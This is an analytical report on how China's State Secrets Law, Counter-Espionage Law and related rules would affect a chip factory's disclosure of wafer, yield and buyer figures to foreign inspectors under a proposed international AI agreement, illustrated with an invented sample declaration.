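# Chinese secrecy, data and counter-espionage law and the disclosure of chip production to foreign inspectors

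## What a chip-production declaration would contain, and which Chinese rules it meets

A chip-production declaration is a formal statement of how many semiconductor chips a factory can make, how many it has made and who received them. No treaty requires one today. The idea comes from proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these proposals rely on controlling hardware, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised processors that come from a few very large factories.

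Such an agreement would achieve little without China, which designs and makes its own AI chips. But a factory manager there who gave production records to a foreign inspector could break several of China's strict laws on state secrets, espionage and the transfer of data abroad. Whether Chinese law would permit the disclosure depends on which figures the declaration contains, who hands them over and who receives them. Whether the inspector comes from an international body or another state can also matter legally.

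### Measuring what a fab makes

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that measure 300 millimetres across in modern plants. The industry states a fab's output in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a month. Installed capacity is the number it could start with all its machines running, and utilisation is the share of that capacity in use. An advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months, so most wafers finished in March were started around December. The counts of wafers started and finished therefore differ whenever production is rising or falling, and a careful declaration would give both.

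Wafer counts alone reveal little about AI chip production, because the same plant may make processors for phones. The process generation is a label such as "7 nanometres", and a smaller number means denser and usually faster circuits. It narrows down what the plant could be making, because makers of AI chips want the densest process they can get.

The next item is yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work. Yield depends heavily on equipment, and export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC nevertheless produced and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022. SMIC used an older type of machine and exposed the same layer several times, which makes each wafer much more expensive and lowers yield by raising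 the chance of a defect. A Chinese yield figure therefore also indicates how well the country is coping with the export controls, which gives Beijing a good reason to guard it.

Before working chips on a wafer become finished products, the factory or another company has to cut up the wafer, test the pieces and package the good ones with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Some products combine two pieces of silicon in one package, so 300,000 working pieces make 150,000 such processors. A declaration has to state whether it counts pieces or finished processors.

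The declaration also has to define what counts as one factory. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. They effectively operate as one fab, but US regulators treat them as two, and only one is on the US trade blacklist. If a declaration copied that division, wafers could start in a declared building and finish in an undeclared one.

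### What the AI proposals ask of chip factories

Chips are much easier to count at the factory than after their sale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors follow every new chip from fabrication onward, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Of the eight proposals they compare, six would track chip production, three would send inspectors into fabs, and two would cap output.

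The most detailed treaty text among them comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led jointly by the United States and China, with a technical body to run the inspections. Under Article VI of the draft, monitoring runs from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips stops where monitoring is not feasible. The coalition's council may also limit annual production, so that no country builds up spare capacity and then races ahead after leaving the agreement.

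Scher and colleagues leave the methods for monitoring inside a fab, and the definition of a chip-production facility, to an annex they have not written. Other parts of the draft give some idea of the level of detail. Each country would file a register of its larger chip clusters, with location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. To find chips already in use, the authorities would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers, including Huawei, and international inspectors could check samples.

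Short passages in two other papers fill part of the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspections to confirm that fabs "have the manufacturing capacity claimed" and are not producing chips without authorisation, using cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspection as a way to check that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips or makes only authorised designs.

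Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, are more doubtful. They warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that mutual verification of advanced chip production may be politically infeasible, because leading fabrication processes involve highly sensitive corporate and state secrets. But they are mainly concerned with proving what a chip contains, for example that it has no hidden circuit. Counting chips requires less disclosure, since an inspector can learn that a fab made 300,000 chips without learning how it made them.

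These proposals contain very little on Chinese law. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude legal and sovereignty frictions from their analysis, and Harack and colleagues treat secrecy in fabs as a political problem. Scher and colleagues discuss domestic law only for the United States, covering the statute that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the constitutional rule on compensation for seized property, and secrecy orders on patents. Their draft obliges the international technical body to protect "state secrets" after it receives the information, but it does not give anyone in China permission to send that information. The same article requires the body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so a Chinese declaration to the body would also be a disclosure to the American government.

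### A sample declaration

The proposals do not include a form that a fab could fill in, so the table below provides one for an invented fab in China. The figures cover one month and are illustrative round numbers, not estimates for any real plant.

| Item | Entry by the invented fab |
|---|---|
| 1. Installed capacity | 12,500 wafers a month |
| 2. Wafers started and finished, by process generation | 10,000 started and 10,000 finished, all 7-nanometre |
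| 3. Yield | 50% |
| 4. Finished AI chips, by product and buyer | 300,000 of one model: 200,000 to a cloud company, 100,000 to a state-owned telecoms operator |
| 5. On-site access to production records | Foreign inspectors may read wafer logs, test results and shipping records at the fab |

Each wafer has room for 60 candidate chips, about what a 300-millimetre wafer holds when the chips are very large, as AI chips tend to be. To keep things simple, each product uses one piece of silicon and no chips are lost in packaging. The sum is then:

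10,000 wafers × 60 candidate chips × 0.50 = 300,000 working chips

If the fab withholds both its yield and its count of finished chips, an inspector who knows only that 600,000 candidate chips left the line that month has to guess the output. If the yield could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the output could be anywhere from 120,000 to 480,000 chips, a fourfold range. Each percentage point of yield changes the output by 6,000 chips a month, or 72,000 a year.

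Declaring the finished chips while withholding the yield would take away the check on cheating. A fab might report 240,000 finished chips for a month and explain that the other 360,000 candidates failed. An honest fab with a 40% yield would report the same figures as a fab with a 50% yield that had sent 60,000 good chips somewhere else. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Even if the Chinese chip had only a tenth of an H100's speed, the chips diverted in that month would equal 6,000 H100s, or 375 times the threshold.

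The compromise does not keep the yield secret either. Anyone who knows the number of finished wafers, the size of the chip and the number of working chips can calculate it. A Chinese official who regards yield as secret would have to consider the wafer and chip counts together, even if each seemed harmless alone. The fab could instead declare a yield range, say 45% to 55%. That puts output between 270,000 and 330,000 chips, a gap of 60,000, which is as large as the diversion in the example.

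Installed capacity would reveal how much the fab could quickly increase production. Using its 2,500 idle wafer starts would add 75,000 chips a month at the same yield. The list of buyers could expose a customer in the military or the security services. On-site access is probably the hardest item to grant, because wafer logs and test results are closely tied to the process recipe, and an inspector checking a count might learn something about how SMIC or Huawei solved a manufacturing problem. Without those records, however, inspectors could not verify the other four items.

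### The ranks of Chinese rules

China's Legislation Law ranks the country's legal rules. Statutes, which the National People's Congress (the national legislature) or its Standing Committee passes, rank below the Constitution. The State Secrets Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the Data Security Law are all statutes. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below statutes and often fill in their detail. Rules from ministries and similar bodies, usually called "measures" or "provisions", rank below those regulations. A lower rule may not contradict a higher one, and a ministry may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council act. The Constitution does not specify where treaties rank.

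For an AI agreement, a rule's legal rank determines who would have to act. If the only obstacle to declaring wafer starts were a ministry's measure, the ministry could rewrite it. If the obstacle were in a statute, the Standing Committee would have to amend it, unless the statute allows an official body to approve the disclosure. Chinese secrecy and data laws often provide for such approvals. The statutes also tend to be brief and general, so whether a figure is sensitive often depends on a much lower-ranking list or catalogue.

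Five bodies would have a claim on the sample declaration:

- The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, the secrecy administration, supervises classification and helps to settle what counts as a state secret in each field. Capacity and yield would concern it most.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It would take an interest in foreign inspectors on the factory floor, and in the employees who talk to them.
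- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reviews exports of "important data", the legal category for data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the chip industry and has a large part in deciding which industrial data are important. It would be the natural collector of the figures.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and trade countermeasures. It could come in where inspectors pick up controlled technology along with the numbers, or where a foreign government uses the numbers against Chinese companies.

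On paper, none of the five agencies can clear the whole declaration alone. MIIT might allow wafer output figures to leave the country, but that would not settle whether they are a state secret. In practice, the leadership of the Communist Party would decide whether to join an AI agreement, and the agencies would probably follow its decision, since the CAC and the secrecy administration are also offices of Party commissions. They would still need to issue formal approvals, because a company or an engineer cannot rely on a general impression that Beijing is in favour.

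### Who is disclosing: state, company or individual

The same number can be lawful in one person's hands and criminal in another's. Take the invented fab's yield of 50%.

The Chinese state has the most freedom to disclose, because its own organs decide what is secret and can reverse those decisions. Disclosure by the state is therefore largely a matter of procedure and political will. The draft by Scher and colleagues suits this approach because it requires governments to file the registers. The fab would report its yield to MIIT, inside China, and the government would pass it on.

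A company may regard its yield as a trade secret that it is free to share with a customer or an investor, but it cannot decide for itself that the figure is neither a state secret nor important data. When inspectors read test results at the fab, the company is disclosing them directly to foreigners, so it needs clearance for those records and those recipients. The government's signature on a treaty may not provide that clearance.

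Individuals have the least legal protection. An authorisation that covers a company's written records may not cover what an engineer says in an interview. Whistleblowers are more exposed because they act without any authorisation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require every party to protect people who report concealed chips or false declarations, void any confidentiality agreement that prevents such reports, and ban reprisals, including criminal prosecution. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical fab told the technical body about the 60,000 missing chips. The draft would require China to protect that engineer, but under its present secrecy and counter-espionage laws China could prosecute. The draft commits parties to amend their statutes where necessary, but only on penalties for banned AI research.

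## The State Secrets Law as revised in 2024

The State Secrets Law sets out broad fields and a test of harm, but contains no rule about chips. The secrecy administration and the ministries fill in the details through lists for each industry, some of which are themselves secret. The law also lets officials approve the disclosure of state secrets to foreigners, so the government could in principle hand over even a classified yield figure without amending the statute. The Standing Committee passed the current version in February 2024, and it took effect that May. It was still the latest version in March 2026, according to *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026), a translation by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency.

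### How a production figure becomes a state secret

Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, has been identified as secret through the legal procedure, and is restricted for a limited time to a limited group of people. A fab's yield figure, however sensitive, meets this definition only after a body with the power to classify it has done so.

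Article 13 lists the fields that state secrets can fall under: major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security and criminal investigation, and anything else the secrecy administration adds. Officials should classify a secret matter in one of these fields if its leak could harm the country's security or interests. AI chip output fits easily under economic development, and yield under science and technology. The previous version of the law had the same fields, as Human Rights in China's translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010), shows. Foreign affairs includes anything China has promised another country it will keep confidential, so declarations that other countries filed under an AI agreement could become Chinese state secrets when they reached Beijing.

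The law has three levels of secrecy. The periods and powers below come from the full Chinese text, Xinhua's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024).

| Level | Harm a leak would cause | Usual maximum period | Who can classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |
| Confidential | Any other harm | 10 years | Central, provincial and city-level bodies |

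A monthly wafer count classified at the lowest level could therefore stay secret for ten years, which is too long for an inspector who needs current figures.

A company has no classification power of its own. However, the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules in force since May 2025, allow government bodies to authorise an organisation to classify information if it produces an average of at least six new secrets a year over three years. A fab with steady military work might qualify, but one that makes only commercial chips probably would not. The commercial fab's figures would most likely become subject to classification when they reached a ministry.

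The official who receives them has to consult the scope of secret matters for the relevant sector. This document has a main text and a catalogue that lists each secret item with its level of secrecy, its maximum period, who may know it and which tier of government produces it. Under the 2025 rules, the secrecy administration issues these documents alone or with the responsible ministry, and they circulate only "within the relevant range", which can mean only among the officials who use them. If the contents are secret, the document has to be classified.

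Some of the catalogues are public, including those for the courts, the prosecutors and the judicial administration, which the advocacy group Human Rights in China has translated. The main text for surveying and mapping is also public, in the Ministry of Natural Resources and National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定* (2020). No catalogue for the chip industry appears to be public. Even a published main text may not help much, because the surveying one mostly repeats the statute's test of harm. Its lowest level of secrecy covers anything whose leak would damage the country's core surveying technology or the protection of its intellectual property. A similar clause for chips would easily cover the yield of a 7-nanometre process.

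So the managers of a commercial fab may be unable to read the catalogue that determines whether they can talk about their own factory. Foreign treaty negotiators would have the same problem, and could agree on a five-item form before learning that two of the items had been classified in China for years.

If the invented fab reports its 50% yield to MIIT, the official handling the file checks the catalogue and proposes a secrecy level, a period and a group of permitted readers. A designated classification officer approves the proposal, and the office keeps a written record. The office then marks the document with the level, a star and the period, for example "confidential ★ 10 years". *China's Expansive State Secret Laws Explained*, by the translation firm CBL, warns that agencies often copy the body of a document without the label, so a recipient may not know that the contents are secret.

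The 2025 rules also prohibit officials from classifying information that is already lawfully public, information whose spread nobody can control, or trade secrets. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *浦东新区集成电路行业企业商业秘密保护指南*, a guide for chip companies in the district of Pudong, calls trade secrets a company's lifeline, and a fab could argue that its yield is a trade secret and therefore cannot be classified. That argument is probably weak for an advanced process, because an official who thinks a leak would hurt the country can answer that the figure is no longer merely a trade secret.

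If a figure seems to meet the statutory test but is not in the catalogue, the official must treat it as secret before asking for a decision. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), the regulation that implements the law, gives the official's office ten working days to refer the question to the secrecy administration, which has another ten to decide. If two offices disagree about the level of a figure that one of them has already classified, the highest level either proposes applies until the dispute is settled.

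Two further rules could extend secrecy to figures that look harmless. The first covers derived documents, so a report that summarises a state secret, or adds detail to it, takes on the classification of the original. This could affect a fab whose process came out of a classified state research project, since the Ministry of Science and Technology and National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *科学技术保密规定* (2015) extends secrecy protection to the results of research projects as well as the plans. Under the second rule, if figures become sensitive when combined and no catalogue mentions the combination, the office must protect them and refer the matter to the central ministry for that industry, which for chips would presumably be MIIT. The total wafer count for all Chinese fabs might therefore be withheld even if a single fab's count could be released.

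### What the 2024 revision changed

NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) sets the 2010 law, the October 2023 draft and the final text side by side. Many of the changes concern how officials manage secrets. The revision wrote the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work into the statute and required an annual review of existing secrets. It required officials to follow principles of necessity and reasonableness when drawing up the catalogues, and encouraged them to mark the secret part of a document where they can. It also added the rule on combined data. The implementing regulation, in force since 1 September 2024, requires every body with classification power to keep its own list of secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

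The revised law lets the secrecy administration grant classification power in "special circumstances", a change that worried foreign lawyers more than later rules justify. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* interpreted this as including urgent cases and raised the concern that companies would no longer be able to tell what was secret. The 2025 rules describe more routine situations, such as an organisation with no superior body or an application that spans several industries, though they also leave the secrecy administration some discretion. It must grant the power in writing, normally for no more than five years, and the recipient cannot pass it on.

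The most disputed addition is Article 64, which requires state bodies and other organisations that handle state secrets to protect their work secrets. A work secret is information that such an organisation produces or obtains in the course of its duties, and that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if leaked. The article leaves the details to separate rules.

The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China complained that the range of sensitive subjects kept growing, making it harder for companies to get the information they need for investment decisions. WilmerHale warned that work secrets could include what a company learns through ordinary research and due diligence, and expected more self-censorship. Winston & Strawn, in *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024), regarded most of the revision as modernisation but thought companies might have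 to adjust how they review documents before sending them abroad.

Other analysts read the article as a rule for officials. The commentator Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, notes that the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets, and compares these to the US government's "controlled unclassified information". Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* likewise finds that the amendments mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. In *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024), Baker McKenzie expects no substantial effect on most multinationals' ordinary business, but advises more care in high technology.

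The narrower reading fits the texts better. Article 64 puts the duty on the organisations that hold the information, and the implementing regulation provides for disciplinary action against their responsible staff when a serious leak occurs. Neither creates a penalty for an outsider who receives a work secret. But this does little to help an AI agreement, because officials would be the ones handing over the declaration. The regulation requires each central ministry to define the work secrets of its own field, so MIIT could choose whether to put factory production returns on its list. If it did, an official there could not simply pass them to an inspector, even if no state secret were involved.

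### Approval for disclosure to foreigners

Article 37 matters most for inspections. It requires an organisation to follow "relevant state provisions" when it provides state secrets to a party outside mainland China or to an institution that such a party has set up inside it, and when foreign staff need to know a secret for their work. The article does not distinguish between inspectors from an international body and those from another state.

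Article 30, the equivalent article in the 2010 law, required both a confidentiality agreement and approval from a department of the State Council or of a provincial government. The 2024 statute no longer names the approving body or mentions the agreement. Article 44 of the implementing regulation now requires the organisation to carry out a review and assessment, sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient and see that the recipient follows the secrecy rules. Having these details in a regulation is an advantage for an AI agreement, because the State Council could write a special procedure for inspectors without going to the legislature, but neither text specifies who approves a disclosure or on what grounds. Morrison Foerster expected further rules, possibly modelled on those for data exports.

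Permission to show a document to an inspector would not automatically include permission to take it out of China. Article 28 of the law forbids anyone to mail or ship secret documents out of the country and requires separate approval to carry or transmit them abroad. The regulation prohibits taking top-secret documents out of the country unless other state rules allow it. An agreement would therefore have to provide a secure transmission channel or a reading room in China.

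Chinese law limits knowledge of a state secret to as few people as possible, and an outside organisation can be given access only if the body that classified the information consents. This would create another difficulty for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because its technical body would share every declaration with the American government. China would therefore have to approve the American government as a recipient as well as the technical body, which is a much bigger political decision than admitting a few international inspectors.

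China could also declassify the figures. Under Article 20, information that an organisation has classified counts as declassified once that organisation officially publishes it. Or the State Council could issue a regulation requiring fabs to publish certain figures, since officials may not classify what the law requires to be public. Both methods suit figures that China is willing to make public, but not figures it would declare to the inspectorate in confidence.

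### Criminal liability and unmarked material

The main criminal risk comes from Article 111 of the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who steals, gathers, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or person abroad. The normal sentence is five to ten years in prison, with up to five years for minor cases and ten years to life for especially serious ones. Article 113 allows the death penalty in the gravest cases. Because Article 111 covers only illegal supply, giving inspectors a figure with valid approval should not be an offence.

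The lack of a secrecy mark is a poor defence for disclosing material without approval. In a 2001 interpretation, the Supreme People's Court told judges to convict anyone who supplied unmarked material abroad and knew, or should have known, that it bore on national security and interests. The court defined "intelligence" as matters bearing on national security and interests that are not yet public or that should not be made public under the relevant rules. An engineer could therefore break Article 111 by giving a foreign inspector a yield figure that nobody had classified. The definition of espionage in the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国反间谍法* (2023), the Counter-Espionage Law, is similarly broad.

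Courts have applied the intelligence offence to commercial goods. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that a court in Hefei sentenced the former head of an agricultural company to 18 months in January 2024 for selling five kinds of parent rice seed. According to the report, the buyer was a company that a foreign intelligence agency had set up in China, and the seller had remarked that exporting the seed was illegal. The case is therefore less alarming for an engineer who speaks to an official inspector, but the seed was something that a seed company sells.

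When investigators are unsure whether leaked material is secret, they ask the secrecy administration for an appraisal. The implementing regulation allows 30 days for this, with an extension of another 30, and covers intelligence as well as state secrets. In theory the appraisal establishes the material's status at the time it changed hands, but to a defendant it can look like classification after the fact.

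For example, Xue Feng, a geologist born in China who had become an American citizen, worked for IHS, an American consultancy that sells data to the energy industry. He helped it buy a database of the locations and geological details of more than 30,000 oil and gas wells belonging to the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation. Chinese state security officers detained him in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and a fine of 200,000 yuan for gathering intelligence and illegally supplying state secrets abroad. A higher court rejected his appeal in 2011, and China released and deported him in 2015.

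Xue's defenders said that the database was a commercial product of a kind that oil companies elsewhere buy openly, and that the authorities classified it only after IHS had bought it. If they were right about the timing, looking for a secrecy mark would not have helped Xue. Under the 2001 interpretation, the missing mark mattered little anyway if the court believed that a geologist should have recognised the importance of the data. Winston & Strawn still advises companies to allow for retroactive classification when they review Chinese documents.

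A database of wells is closely parallel to a register of fabs. Both describe the physical capacity of a strategic industry, and both are valuable as a whole even though each entry may be harmless. The main difference is that IHS had no agreement with the Chinese government, whereas an inspector would have one. A fab employee would still need to know that the approval covered the specific figure and recipient.

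Moving the handover to Hong Kong would not help either. The city's Safeguarding National Security Ordinance, passed in March 2024, protects the state secrets of both mainland China and Hong Kong, and its definition of them covers economic and social development. According to Winston & Strawn, the ordinance punishes anyone who unlawfully acquires, possesses or discloses such secrets, or who leaves Hong Kong with them. Lawyers in American cases had often used the city as neutral ground for questioning mainland witnesses, but the firm now considers it less suitable for sensitive industries.

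### The sample declaration under the secrecy rules

Of the five items, installed capacity is the easiest to release. Large industrial firms already report the capacity of their main products to the government under the National Bureau of Statistics' *工业统计报表制度* (2025), and listed chipmakers publish some company-wide totals, which officials can no longer classify. The invented fab's figure of 12,500 wafers a month is more revealing because it describes a single plant. Comparing it with wafer starts also shows the plant's spare capacity, so the figure could be confidential if the chip catalogue has an entry on reserve or wartime capacity. If it has no such entry, release would require at most a ministry's consent.

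The wafer output is more sensitive, mainly because it is labelled "all 7-nanometre". A foreign government would learn little from a count of 10,000 wafers alone. By adding the process label, China would officially confirm how much advanced production one fab achieves despite export controls. A sensible compromise might be for the fab to give MIIT the full breakdown and the government to declare it under an Article 37 approval. The combined total for all fabs would need its own review.

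Yield is the figure most likely to be a state secret. It may derive from state research, and an official could easily argue that its leak would help the countries behind the export controls. Declaring a range of 45% to 55% might not solve the problem, because a summary of a classified figure is also classified. The body that classified the yield could avoid this by marking only the exact number as secret. It would also have to check the rest of the form, because the wafer and chip counts could still reveal the exact yield.

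For finished chips, the total of 300,000 raises mostly the same problem, but identifying the buyers raises a different one. Sales to a cloud company are normally a commercial matter, and China Securities Regulatory Commission rules let listed companies withhold customer names in some circumstances. Sales to a military customer are different because the Central Military Commission writes the military secrecy catalogue and MIIT cannot release military secrets. A fab that named every buyer except the military one would reveal the secret by the omission. Reporting buyers by broad category would avoid this but make it harder for inspectors to trace the chips to a data centre.

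On-site access would need the most permissions. Article 40 forbids opening a site that is a state secret without official approval, and a fab with military contracts may have such areas. Even in a commercial plant, wafer logs and test results could contain details that nobody has compared with the catalogue. Managers would have to review the records before the visit, get approval for named inspectors to see anything classified, and have those inspectors sign confidentiality agreements. An engineer whose answer went beyond the approved records could still be supplying intelligence abroad, so the approval would have to cover interviews explicitly.

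## The Counter-Espionage Law as revised in 2023

The Counter-Espionage Law covers more information than the State Secrets Law because it can apply to unclassified documents. It gives the MSS and its local offices powers to search, seize and question, and lets them punish acts too minor for a criminal court. The law should not stop the Chinese government from filing a declaration, since handing over information counts as espionage only when done illegally. The main risk is to fab employees who tell an inspector more than the government has approved.

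The Standing Committee passed the original law in 2014 and the revised version on 26 April 2023. The revision took effect on 1 July 2023.

### What counts as espionage

Article 4 defines espionage in six clauses. In the official English translation, China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), they cover:

1. activities that endanger China's national security, if a spy organisation or its agents carry them out, direct them, fund them or collude in them;
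2. joining a spy organisation, accepting a task from one, or going over to one;
3. stealing, spying out, buying or illegally providing sensitive information for a foreign party that is not a spy organisation, or inducing an official to turn against China;
4. cyberattacks by or for a spy organisation on state bodies, organisations that handle secrets, or key information infrastructure;
5. pointing out targets to an enemy;
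6. "other espionage activities".

The law also applies to spy organisations that use Chinese territory or citizens against a third country, if this endangers China's own security.

The clause on sensitive information matters most for inspections. It applies to any overseas "institution, organization, or individual", which is broad enough to include an international inspectorate, a foreign ministry or a consulting firm. The 2023 revision extended the clause from state secrets and intelligence to any other document, data, material or article "related to national security or interests". The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law*, thinks this could include important data, a category that needs official clearance before export. A fab's wafer logs could easily fit the new wording too.

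State security officers must still show that someone stole, spied out, bought or illegally provided sensitive information, not just that a foreigner received it. A Chinese participant must also have acted in collusion with the foreign party, on its instructions or with its money. A fab that published its capacity in an annual report on its own initiative would not meet this test, even if foreign analysts read it.

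The English translations differ on whether "illegally" applies to purchasing as well as providing. The official text has "illegally purchasing or providing", while LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2023)* (2023) has "purchase, or illegally provide". The LexisNexis version is closer to the Chinese, which places the word directly before the verb for providing. Under either translation, the word protects someone who hands over information with permission, as it does in Article 111 of the Criminal Law.

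The Counter-Espionage Law has no approval procedure of its own for such disclosures, so their legality depends on the secrecy and data-export rules. The MSS therefore would not legally have to issue a separate permit for the declaration, but Beijing would almost certainly consult the ministry anyway.

Inspectors have less explicit protection, because the law does not apply the qualifier "illegally" to stealing or spying out. An inspector who reads approved records at the fab's invitation is not spying in the ordinary sense. But an inspector who photographs a machine outside the agreed route, or presses an engineer about the process recipe, would have a weaker defence. An agreement could reduce this risk by listing the records inspectors may read, the rooms they may enter and the subjects they may discuss.

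The inspector's employer matters as well. Accepting a task from a spy organisation is espionage even if the task involves no sensitive information, and the clause does not contain the word "illegally". If a foreign government put intelligence officers on its inspection team, a fab employee who agreed to help them could be punished for providing even a harmless wafer count. Inspectors from an international body would pose less risk to the employee, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would weaken that advantage by letting Washington see everything the inspectors collected.

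### Searches, seizures and travel bans

State security offices can use their main powers under this law without asking a court. The table shows who must approve each one.

| Power | Who approves | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine phones, computers and software | Head of a city-level state security office, or higher | Officers may seize equipment only if its owner fails to remove a security risk |
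| Read and take documents and data | Same | No more than the task requires |
| Summon someone for questioning | Head of the department handling the case | Eight hours, or 24 in complex cases that could lead to detention or prosecution |
| Search people and premises | Head of a city-level office, or higher | There must be a suspected link to espionage |
| Seal, seize or freeze property | Same | Property unrelated to the case is exempt |
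| Stop a suspect from leaving China | Provincial-level office, or higher | The ban ends when the reason for it ends |

The powers over devices and data extend to "relevant" individuals and organisations, who need not be suspects. Officers could therefore examine an inspector's laptop or copy the fab's test database after a visit. The law has no exemption for diplomats or international officials, so any immunity would have to come from other laws or from the agreement itself. Inspectors could not promise an engineer that an interview would remain confidential, because Article 32 requires people to provide information truthfully during an espionage investigation and forbids them to refuse.

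Foreigners can be barred from leaving China only if they are suspected of espionage, but the MSS can also bar Chinese citizens who might harm national security, or cause major losses to national interests, once abroad. It could use this power to prevent a Chinese fab engineer from giving evidence at an inspectorate's headquarters abroad. The MSS can also have the immigration authorities refuse entry to a foreigner who may endanger national security. Unless an agreement restricted that power, the ministry could use it to veto individual inspectors.

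Some fabs may also have special duties to keep outsiders away. The law requires "key entities vulnerable to espionage" to train their staff and to protect places that hold confidential information, for example by isolating them or closing them off. According to Hogan Lovells, the authorities keep the list secret but notify each organisation in writing. A fab on the list would have to reconcile inspections with its security plan. Its employees, like everyone else in China, must promptly report any espionage they discover, which could lead a cautious worker to report an ordinary conversation with an inspector.

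If espionage amounts to a crime, the Criminal Law sets the punishment. Lesser cases carry much lighter penalties, according to China Daily's translation of the Counter-Espionage Law. An individual faces a warning or up to 15 days in detention, with or without a fine, or a fine alone. The same penalties apply to anyone who knowingly helps. The fine is normally up to 50,000 yuan for an individual and 500,000 yuan for a company, but if the illegal gains reach those limits, it becomes one to five times the gains. The MSS can also advise the responsible regulator to suspend a company's operations or revoke its licences, which would be far worse for a fab than the fine.

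People who disagree with an administrative penalty have 60 days to request a review, and can then sue. But if the MSS decides to deport a foreigner, that decision is final and brings a ten-year ban on returning.

### How much the revision changed

Just before the law took effect, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned companies about it in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023). The center argued that China had expanded the definition of espionage "without defining terms", and concluded that Chinese authorities could treat any document or data as relevant to national security, creating risks for companies, journalists and researchers.

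Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who founded the translation site China Law Translate, judged in May that the revision was "probably less consequential than some imagine", according to Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023). He argued that many of the amendments incorporated powers the authorities had gradually acquired through other rules since 2014.

Some practising lawyers also thought that parts of the revision changed little. A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage law* (2023) cites the Supreme People's Court's 2001 interpretation, which already covered material with no secrecy marking. The firm therefore doubts that the words added in 2023 make much difference to criminal cases. It also finds little new in the exit bans for suspects, since the earlier implementing rules and the 2013 law on entry and exit contained similar restrictions. Hogan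 Lovells counts summonses, body searches, inquiries into assets and travel bans as additions to this law, but notes that other Chinese legislation already provided for most of them.

On criminal liability, Daum and the lawyers have the better argument, but the American agency is right that the law leaves key terms undefined. This matters more for the lighter penalties, which state security offices impose themselves. A&O Shearman notes that the law does not say what state of mind these penalties require, and suggests that something like negligence might be enough. If so, an engineer could spend 15 days in detention for a careless answer that no court would treat as a crime.

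Vague wording can also change behaviour without any prosecutions. Daum told AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2023), that the definition gave the authorities more latitude and would probably have a "chilling effect" on Chinese citizens in contact with foreigners. Raids on foreign consulting and due-diligence firms that spring had already made companies nervous. Fab employees might therefore refuse to answer an inspector's questions, even those the government has approved.

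### The engineer who had worked for CXMT

The first South Korean whom China prosecuted for espionage after the revision was a chip engineer in his fifties. He had worked at Samsung Electronics as a specialist in ion implantation, a process that fires charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. In 2016 he joined ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a memory-chip maker in Hefei, and later moved to other Chinese chip companies.

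State security officers in Hefei arrested the chip engineer in December 2023. According to Yam News' *國情院駁台灣情資換人 被拘者是晶片工程師* (2026), which draws on South Korean reports, they questioned him in a local hotel for about five months before sending the case to prosecutors in May 2024. The 24-hour limit on questioning evidently gave him little protection, probably because a criminal investigation follows the Criminal Procedure Law instead. His trial has ended, but at the end of November 2026 he was still detained, awaiting a verdict.

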